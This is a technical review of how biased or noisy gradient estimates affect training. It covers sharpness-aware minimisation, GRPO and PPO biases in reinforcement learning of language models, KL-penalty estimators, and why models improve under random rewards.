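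In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) partly defend the link between sharpness and generalisation. They agree that single measures correlate weakly with generalisation, but find that sharpness and a measure of the network's complexity together explain it well in a range of settings. The result depends on how far they perturb the parameters when measuring sharpness, and some failures remain. SAM's gains on images don't depend on this debate, because Foret and colleagues measured them directly as test error. But a developer can't assume that a change that flattens the minimum will improve the model.

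### Language models

Language models have usually been trained on each text only once. Each minibatch is then new data, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss on new text. There is no gap between training loss and test loss that a biased method could reduce.

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether the noise from small batches helps, using GPT-2-small and two image networks. When the data repeated, small batches eventually led to a lower loss on new data than large ones. When the data were fresh, large batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. If a run switched from small to large batches partway through, its loss soon dropped and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start. So the noise had slowed training without leading it to a different kind of solution. Weight decay could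 still help in a single pass over the data, so some changes to the stated loss are useful even without overfitting.

SAM can harm language models trained without repeating any data. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, tested it on such models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. In a model with 24 million parameters, SAM cut the largest curvature from 10.6 to 2.7, but the loss on new text rose from 3.69 to 3.71. Singh and colleagues attribute this to SAM lowering curvature by making the model more confident in its predictions, whether or not they are right. In language models, this effect dominates SAM's penalty.

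Their remedy, Functional-SAM, makes the gradient wrong more selectively. By the chain rule, the gradient combines the error in each output with how the outputs respond to the parameters. Functional-SAM takes the errors at w and the responses at the uphill point, which removes most of the pressure towards overconfidence. When the uphill move was also rescaled as in AdamW, the loss was 3.63 for the small model, against 3.69 for AdamW alone, and 2.61 against 2.63 at 1.2 billion parameters. These comparisons used equal numbers of steps, but each Functional-SAM step took twice the computation, so they do not show an advantage at equal compute. No text was repeated, so the improvement must come from more effective optimisation rather than less overfitting.

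Such methods may soon become more useful. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, expect the supply of data to limit pretraining before computing power does, which would force developers to reuse text. In small experiments with limited data, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that 8 to 32 passes over the text worked best, depending on model size. Models trained this way overfit, and recent papers mostly address this without changing the gradient itself. Yang and colleagues average the predictions of several models, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) varies what the model has to predict from each text. Vyas and colleagues' results with repeated data suggest that noisier or biased updates could also help, but this is a prediction from much smaller experiments.

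The clearest benefit so far appears after pretraining. Fine-tuning and quantisation move the parameters away from where pretraining left them, and in a flat region this movement increases the original loss less. This argument doesn't require flat minima to generalise better. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM, with larger learning rates, or with a shorter final period of falling learning rates. All three methods improved the models' performance after fine-tuning and reduced the loss of earlier ability by up to 80%. A short phase of SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an existing model with about a billion parameters, reduced the ability lost to fine-tuning on mathematics by 31% and the ability lost to 4-bit quantisation by 40%.

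## Do biased gradients help or hurt in reinforcement learning of language models?

After pretraining, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning. The model answers questions in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Standard methods depart from the exact gradient of the reward in several places, some deliberately and some accidentally, even though the reward almost matches the real objective, since both count correct answers.

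### The policy gradient for sampled answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient of the expected reward is then the average, over sampled answers, of

R × Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ),

where π(oₜ) is the probability of token t given the question and the earlier tokens. This is REINFORCE applied to a whole answer. Every token in a correct answer gets the same push, whether or not it helped.

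Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient. A common method is to sample G answers to the same question and, for each answer, subtract the average reward of the other answers from its reward. The result is the answer's advantage, and the gradient stays unbiased because the baseline doesn't depend on that answer. Using the average of all G answers instead only multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows, so a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

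### What PPO and GRPO change

Generating answers takes time, so PPO makes several updates with each batch. After the first update, the answers come from an older version of the model. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. For each token with advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

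where clip limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old model gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the answer was correct, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability exceeds 0.12. If the answer was wrong, this happens once the probability falls below 0.08.

PPO's gradient is biased in two ways. It weights each token by its own ratio, which ignores how the update has changed the chance of reaching that point in the answer, and ratio clipping then drops some tokens altogether. An exact correction would weight the whole answer by the product of its token ratios, but that product is extremely noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Accepting the two biases lets PPO make several updates from each batch with much less variance. When each batch is used for only one update, all the ratios are 1 and both biases vanish.

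PPO normally trains a second network to estimate advantages, which takes a lot of computation for a language model. GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead takes each answer's reward, subtracts the mean reward of its group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also averages PPO's expression over the tokens of each answer, dividing by the answer's length. Both divisions bias the gradient even when all the ratios are 1.

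If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the exact gradient weights that question by p(1 − p). GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)), which leaves a weight of √(p(1 − p)). Under the exact gradient, a question with a 50% success rate has 25 times the weight of one with a 1% success rate, but under GRPO it has only 5 times the weight. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions gain weight relative to the rest.

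*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that GRPO, without ratio clipping and with many answers per question, follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of average accuracy, where p is the model's success rate on a question. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% increases 2 arcsin(√p) about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%, although both add the same amount to average accuracy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards therefore gives more weight to questions the model rarely solves, which a developer may want, but it gives the same extra weight to questions the model almost always solves.

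### The length of wrong answers

Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. The exact policy gradient gives every token in both answers a weight of −1. GRPO divides this weight by the answer's length, so each token gets −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. This discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

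Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source versions of PPO that they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. The bias therefore came from the code, as it did with the baselines that Tucker and colleagues investigated. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and dividing by it changes nothing.

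The bias matters for interpreting DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose answers grew much longer during reinforcement learning. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason at length. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed. They found that wrong answers became about eight times as long as before this training, but so did correct ones, which the bias should have kept short. So the bias is probably not the whole explanation, unless a habit of writing long wrong answers carried over to correct ones.

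Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but after the reward levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept growing. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. The bias therefore wasted tokens without clearly lowering accuracy.

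Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters in 27 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and averaged 51.4% over the five test sets. They did not train the same model with GRPO, so we can't tell from these scores how much the correction helped.

Removing the division can also make answers longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one ratio for each answer and clips whole answers. With the usual settings, clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones. The correct answers then dominate the update, and the length bias among them favours short ones. In one run with a vision-language model, GSPO's answers became steadily shorter while GRPO's grew longer.

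The paper's method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length to cancel the division. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average answer length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 37.3% to 41.3%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.6% on AIME 2024 and from 59.2% to 76.3% on AIME 2025. The vision-language model averaged 45.6%, against 43.6% with GSPO and 44.0% with GRPO. Adding harder training questions kept GSPO's answers from shrinking, but LUSPO still led by 2.3 points, so it did more than prevent the collapse in length.

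Whether longer answers help depends on how long they already are. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of their comparisons, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% without a penalty, when its answers exceeded 12,000 tokens. As length increased, the most common answer to each question kept getting more accurate, but individual answers varied more. A gradient biased towards long answers could therefore help a model whose answers are too short but harm one whose answers are already too long. A developer can control length more directly with a length penalty in the reward.

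### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own answers, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to an answer. Nobody can compute this average over all possible answers, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. With r = π_ref/π for a sampled token, the two usual estimates are

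K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

Both are unbiased, because r averages to 1 over the trained model's own tokens. K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Neither is correct in general. The parameters affect the average in two ways, by changing the estimate for each token and by changing how often the model produces that token. The true gradient therefore has two terms:

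average of ∇K + average of K∇log π.

Placing K in the loss gives only the first term, and placing it in the reward gives only the second, so an unbiased estimate of the penalty can have a biased gradient.

Suppose the next token is either "yes" or "no". The reference model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the trained model assigns it 0.8. The true gradient of the KL divergence with respect to θ, the trained model's log-odds of "yes", is 0.222, so gradient descent makes "yes" less likely. The table gives the average gradient for each placement, next to what *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports from training language models with that placement.

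| Estimate and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.222 (exact) | Stable, best test results |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | 0.300 | Stable, lower test results |
| K3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |

The average gradient of K1 in the loss is zero for any model, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. K1 therefore adds noise to the gradient but no penalty on average.

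Putting the K3 estimator in the loss trains the model to reduce a different divergence, the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's tokens instead of the trained model's. Both divergences are zero when the models agree, so training still pulls the model toward the reference model, but with a different strength.

Using K3 in the reward can push the model in the wrong direction. In the example, the K3 penalty is 0.095 for "yes" and 0.584 for "no", so training discourages "no", which the model already produces too rarely. The K1 penalty is 0.470 for "yes" and −0.916 for "no", so it correctly rewards "no".

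Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to collapse at every β. K1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1. When Qwen trained stably with K1 in the loss, the results resembled those without a penalty, as the theory predicts.

They then compared the two stable placements on two mathematics tests and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, using 32 answers per question and three seeds. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6.2% higher in mathematics and 19.1% higher in the sciences, in relative terms, than with K3 in the loss. For Llama, the relative gains were 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences.

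Another experiment showed that the bias was at fault rather than K3 itself. Placing K3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, which in the example add up to −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222. Trained this way, Qwen did about as well as with K1 in the reward and better than with K3 in the loss alone.

The same β gives penalties of different strength, which weakens the comparison. In the example, K3 in the loss produces a gradient 35% larger than the exact one. Larger values of β lowered the scores for both placements, so part of K3's disadvantage may come from too strong a penalty. Values of β below 0.05 might have narrowed the gap.

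The exact gradient of the penalised reward may not be the best choice either. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, it did best without the penalty. Liu and colleagues also left the penalty out, reasoning that it mainly protects against an unreliable learned reward, which isn't a problem when a program checks the answers.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model that generates answers is several updates behind the one being trained. All four placements of the penalty give biased gradients there, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

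### When the biased estimate wins

Sometimes one correct answer among several attempts is enough, for example when tests can pick out a working program. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gradient of pass@k by setting each answer's advantage to the amount it adds to the best result of its group. If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 1 and the others get 0. If two or more are correct, all the advantages are 0, because removing any one answer still leaves a correct one.

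This estimate is unbiased but uses few of the answers. Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the average advantage, which gives the single correct answer an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong answer −1/8. This introduces a mild bias. They prove that the result is an unbiased gradient for the same objective with one fewer answer, here pass@7 instead of pass@8.

Llama 3.1 70B was trained to write competition programs, using a plain policy gradient and PPO. The table shows the percentage of test problems it solved within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

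| Method | Objective in training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Average reward | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient | pass@8, unbiased | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Policy gradient | pass@8, biased | 19.3 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
| PPO | Average reward | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO | pass@8, unbiased | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PPO | pass@8, biased | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

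With PPO, the biased estimate beat the unbiased one on all three measures. With the plain policy gradient, it was slightly worse on two and equal on the third. Changing the objective from average reward to pass@8 had a larger effect than the bias. It raised scores by about 10 to 15 points at 100 attempts and lowered them by 2 to 7 points at one attempt.

*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) gives clearer evidence of why bias can help. It minimises the expected number of attempts before the first correct answer, up to a limit. This multiplies a question's gradient by 1 + 2f + 3f² + 4f³, where f is the probability of a wrong answer, so the hardest questions get up to ten times the weight of the easiest. The program must estimate f from the same eight answers it uses for the gradient.

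The simple method puts the observed share of wrong answers among all eight into the formula. This is biased because the formula is not linear and each answer affects its own weight. An unbiased version estimates each answer's weight from the other seven. If one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 10 in the unbiased version and 6.8 in the biased one. If four are correct, each has an advantage of 2.0 in the unbiased version and 1.6 in the biased one. The biased version shrinks the largest and rarest advantages most, much as gradient clipping shrinks rare large gradients.

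In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 47.6% on five mathematics tests with the biased version and 45.0% with GRPO. The unbiased version scored 1.5 points below GRPO. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues doubled the number of questions per batch and the maximum answer length, the biased version scored 49.5%, the unbiased version 48.3% and GRPO 47.1%. The gap between the biased and unbiased versions narrowed from about 4 points to 1.2.

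The trade-off between bias and variance predicts this, since larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias. Dropping the last term, 4f³, raised the unbiased version to 49.2%, because the highest powers of f are the hardest to estimate from few answers. The remaining difference of 0.3 points means little, especially since Zhang, Xie and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint using the same tests they report.

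### When another model writes the answers

Even an unbiased formula gives a biased gradient if the answers come from a model other than the one being trained. In practice they usually do, because one program generates answers quickly and another computes gradients. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different token probabilities even with identical weights. Storing the generating model's weights in fewer bits increases the difference. Asynchronous training adds further error because the generating model uses old weights for a while.

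*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, October 2026) separates these two sources. Both do harm through the average of ∇log π, the same average that makes K1 in the loss vanish. It is zero at each point in an answer when the trained model samples its own tokens, but not when another model samples them. The leftover term pulls the trained model towards the generating one at points where the average advantage is positive, and pushes the two apart where it is negative.

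The two main corrections are importance sampling and score centring. Importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two models, usually capped, here at 2. The cap avoids very large weights but brings back some of the bias. Score centring instead subtracts the generating model's average of ∇log π.

Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, with three runs per setting. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% when the generating program used current weights at normal precision. They also tested the program with 8-bit weights and with old weights that stayed at their initial values for all 40 steps. The table shows the final accuracy for these two settings.

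| Correction | 8-bit weights | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO's ratio clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Rounding errors stay about the same size throughout training, so subtracting their average effect is enough. The error from old weights grows, because each biased update moves the trained model further from the model that generates the answers, which makes the next update more biased. PPO's clipping didn't stop this because it measured the ratio against the trained model just before each batch, not against the model that had generated the answers. In earlier experiments by Marek and Ryabinin, PPO did work with old weights, and Li, Zhou and Lan attribute the difference to this choice of reference.

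Importance sampling also fails eventually, because a few tokens end up with most of the weight. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, training began to deviate from normal at step 11, when the uneven weights had reduced the effective sample size to less than half the actual size. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose centring the rounding error, clipping the ratio against the model that wrote the answers, and copying the current model parameters to the generating program whenever the effective sample size falls below half the actual size. On the smaller model, this method reached 31.7% accuracy, about the same as using both corrections. On the larger one, copying the parameters prevented collapses that still occurred with clipping alone.

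## Why can a language model improve when its rewards are random?

The biased estimates in the previous section used rewards that depended on whether an answer was correct. Some experimenters have instead rewarded answers by coin toss. Every policy then earns the same expected reward, so the exact gradient is zero. In the policy-gradient formula, a reward independent of the answer only multiplies the average of ∇log π, which is zero when a model samples its own answers. If a model still gets better at mathematics, the cause must be bias or noise in the gradient estimate, or the way people measure the improvement.

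Noise can change the average score even when the average step is zero. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and a random update moves the log-odds of the right one by 1, up or down with equal chance. If the model starts with a success rate of 80%, the update takes it to either 92% or 60%, which average 76%. If it starts with a success rate of 20%, the average rises to 24%. In this simple case, noise helps a weak model a little and harms a strong one.

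### A coin toss that nearly matched the answer key

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Each answer received a reward of 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. In 300 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a label known to be wrong raised it by 24.1.

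Other reward probabilities also worked, including 0.001. At that setting, only about one question in 63 has a rewarded answer among its 16 samples, and GRPO gets no gradient from the other questions. Setting the probability to zero left the model unchanged, as expected.

Most other models did not benefit from random rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and OLMo2-7B improved meaningfully only when the rewards were correct.

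Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised accuracy to about 59.5%, which would account for roughly half of the observed gain. Making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4%, so a prompt alone could produce most of the improvement.

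This helps explain why a shift towards code raises the score, but not why random rewards would shift the model towards code.

### Does ratio clipping supply the push?

Ratio clipping is the only GRPO bias from the previous section that can make training on random rewards move the model in a consistent direction. Dividing by the answer's length or by the standard deviation of the rewards only rescales the advantage, which still averages zero.

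Clipping upsets this balance after the first update on a batch. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, only negative advantages affect the update, so the average update lowers the probability. Likewise, the average update raises a probability that has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping therefore pulls the model back towards the version that generated the answers, but the pull is stronger in one of these cases than in the other.

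Suppose a model has a 0.85 probability of starting an answer with code and a 0.15 probability of starting with prose. Clipping affects prose once its probability leaves the range from 0.12 to 0.18. If the probability of code has drifted up to 0.90, the average pull downwards is proportional to 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If it has drifted down to 0.80, the average pull upwards is proportional to 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The upward pull is stronger, so random drifts in both directions leave a net push towards the more likely option. Shao and colleagues make a similar argument, in which the upper limit for a token with probability 0.85 would be 1.02, which it can never reach, while a token with probability 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024.

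Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found this preference in a problem without a language model. When two options were equally good, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with two methods that follow the policy gradient more faithfully, but with GRPO it rose under one random seed and fell under another. A steady push towards a habit that helps this model can't easily explain the fall.

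To test the effect of clipping, Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. Accuracy rose by about 21 points with clipping but did not reliably improve within 650 steps without it. However, two of these ways worked by making only one update per batch, which cut the number of updates eightfold and gave the model less opportunity to drift for any reason. The third deleted clipping from the code and kept all the updates. Its results varied enormously between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but in the revised abstract of February 2026 they present clipping as the explanation and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

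### The case against clipping

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with almost the same settings and reached the opposite conclusion. The main difference was a prompt that told the model to put its final answer in a box. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, and at most 0.2%. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. With tighter clipping limits, some runs again failed, and the successful ones again reached about 70%. This is good evidence that a model can improve without clipping.

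Their theoretical argument is weaker. They split each answer's contribution to the training objective into a raw term, which is the contribution without clipping, and the correction that clipping makes. They calculate that, in their settings, the raw term is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction in absolute value, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

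The raw term is as likely to be negative as positive, because the advantage is symmetric around zero, so its contributions mostly cancel over many answers, while a small term with a constant sign adds up. Suppose each answer contributes +17 or −17 at random from the raw term and always +1 from clipping. After n answers, the raw terms typically add up to about 17√n in size and the clipping terms to n. The two totals are equal after 289 answers, and each batch in Shao and colleagues' experiment had 1,024. If clipping's contributions also mostly cancelled and only a tenth of their total remained, the two would be equal after about 28 batches.

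These figures are only illustrative. The factor of 17 is a lower bound, and it compares values of the objective, not gradients. The real effect of clipping could be much smaller, but the bound doesn't rule out that clipping matters.

### Entropy and the strength of the model

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping instead controls entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

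The rise in entropy without clipping is also an effect of noise on an average. For a model that chooses between two answers, Chen and colleagues' formula implies that small random updates lower the expected entropy if the likelier answer has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it if the probability is higher. A nearly certain model's entropy is already close to zero, so it can rise much more than it can fall. Chen and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was certain enough for entropy to rise on 358 of 500 training questions.

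Lower entropy can't explain the accuracy gains by itself. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell. On a harder training set, entropy fell under clipping, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Lower entropy means the model gives its usual answers more often, which helps only if those answers are mostly right.

Chen and colleagues think strong models are more likely to improve with random rewards. In one run without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although its gradients exploded at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, though Shao and colleagues saw it improve slowly.

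To explain the pattern, the researchers calculate how much of the learning signal random rewards destroy. If n of 16 answers are correct, true rewards give the correct answers a total advantage of n(16 − n)/16, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this total to zero on average. The loss is 4 when n is 8 and 1.75 when n is 14, so strong models lose less.

However, the loss equals the entire signal in both cases. A strong model loses less only because it would have learned less from true rewards, and the average signal that remains is zero for every model. The loss is also 1.75 when n is 2, so by this formula very weak models would have the same advantage. The same calculation gives a variance of n(16 − n)/64, which helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models.

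Some runs without clipping may improve by chance alone. Suppose random updates gradually make a model use either code or prose in every answer, without favouring either on average. A model that starts by using code in 65% of its answers would end up using only code in about 65% of runs and only prose in the other 35%. At the success rates Shao and colleagues measured, accuracy would be 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. Most runs would improve, but the average over all runs would stay at 49%, so checking for a systematic effect requires including the failed runs in the average.

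### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before. In a survey of reward errors, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

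Shao and colleagues' results on AIME fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but rewards other than the true ones changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation.

Chen and colleagues cite R1-Distill-Llama-8B's gains as evidence against memorisation. But they describe the Llama family as uncontaminated in one place, and in another they say that this model's base and teacher are contaminated with MATH-500.

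Some of the gain may come from how researchers measured the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did. A different prompt, a higher limit on answer length or better extraction of the final answer could produce part of the improvement without training. In some of the papers, the trained model scored below the original model when the original was measured properly. The reported gain is therefore a poor measure of new mathematical ability. These measurement problems do not explain why the model moves towards the expected format, since random rewards do not favour that format either.

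### Gains on new problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided memorised test answers by using newly generated arithmetic word problems. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. One version came from early in mid-training, a late stage that uses more carefully chosen text. It scored 13.5% at the start and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards. Four runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four hardly changed on average.

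Memorised test problems therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the gain was unstable. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. When runs vary as much as those eight did, their average has a standard error of roughly ten points. A model that starts at 13.5% also has much more room to rise than to fall, so noise alone could raise the average.

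Mao and colleagues then tested whether the quality of the sampled answers explains which versions of the model improve. They saved a set of answers from a version at the end of pretraining and another set from the early mid-training version. They trained both versions on both sets, with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates.

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
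|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more from either set. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on how many wrong answers happen to receive a reward. It cannot account for this difference, because both versions saw the same answers and rewards. The averages are far below the best runs, so reporting only the best seed would be misleading.

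In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned from solving the training questions, because they had no solutions. Training seems more likely to have strengthened a useful way of responding to the instruction. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may have become better at producing answers without gaining new knowledge.

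The experiments show that the starting model and the prompt matter, but don't settle whether clipping or noise changes the model. Gupta and Joshi also treat the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. A decisive experiment would train the same model with and without clipping, using the same prompt and number of updates, and report the average over dozens of seeds.

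Random rewards are a useful baseline. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, comparing each method with random rewards, and using problems written after the model's training data cutoff.

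## Is a wrong gradient the right gradient of another objective?

When rewards are random, the stated objective has zero gradient, but GRPO still changes the model, so nobody could predict the direction of the change from that objective. Other wrong gradients became easier to predict once someone found a function whose gradient they match exactly. Per-sample clipping gives the gradient of the mean Huber loss, randomly perturbing the parameters gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, and the biased estimate for pass@8 gives the gradient of pass@7.

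To look for such a hidden objective, fix the parameters θ and average the update over everything random, such as minibatches, sampled answers and noise. Doing this at every θ gives the update field F(θ), which has one component Fᵢ for each parameter. If F is the gradient of some function J, then the derivative of Fᵢ with respect to θⱼ is a second derivative of J, and the order of differentiation makes no difference. The table of all these derivatives, called the Jacobian of F, must therefore be symmetric:

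∂Fᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂Fⱼ/∂θᵢ.

Conversely, if a smooth field F has a symmetric Jacobian throughout a simply connected region, which is one where any loop can shrink to a point, then F is the gradient of some loss J there. Integrating F along any path in the region from a fixed starting point gives J. If even one entry of the Jacobian differs from its mirror image across the diagonal, F is not the gradient of any loss.

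With only one parameter, there are no pairs of parameters to compare, so every continuous field is a gradient. In the clipping example, the average clipped gradient 0.9x − 0.1 is the derivative of 0.45x² − 0.1x, which is lowest at x = 1/9, where training settled.

Following a field that fails the symmetry test may still lower a known function. For example, gradient descent on f(x, y) = x² + xy + y² with twice the step size for y follows a field whose cross derivatives are 1 and 2. The field is therefore not a gradient, but every small enough step still lowers f. A function that never rises along the training path is a Lyapunov function, and looking for one is often the next step when the symmetry test fails.

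### Objectives that depend on the sampling method

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found hidden objectives for a family of methods that train language models on right and wrong answers. In this family, an answer's weight depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other answers to the same question are correct. The average update for a question is then κ(p)∇p, where p is the model's success rate and κ is a function that depends on the method. This is always the gradient of h(p), where h is any function whose slope is κ.

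Rejection sampling is one such method. It generates M answers, trains on the average of the correct ones, and skips the question if there are none. The average update is

((1 − (1 − p)ᴹ)/p) ∇p.

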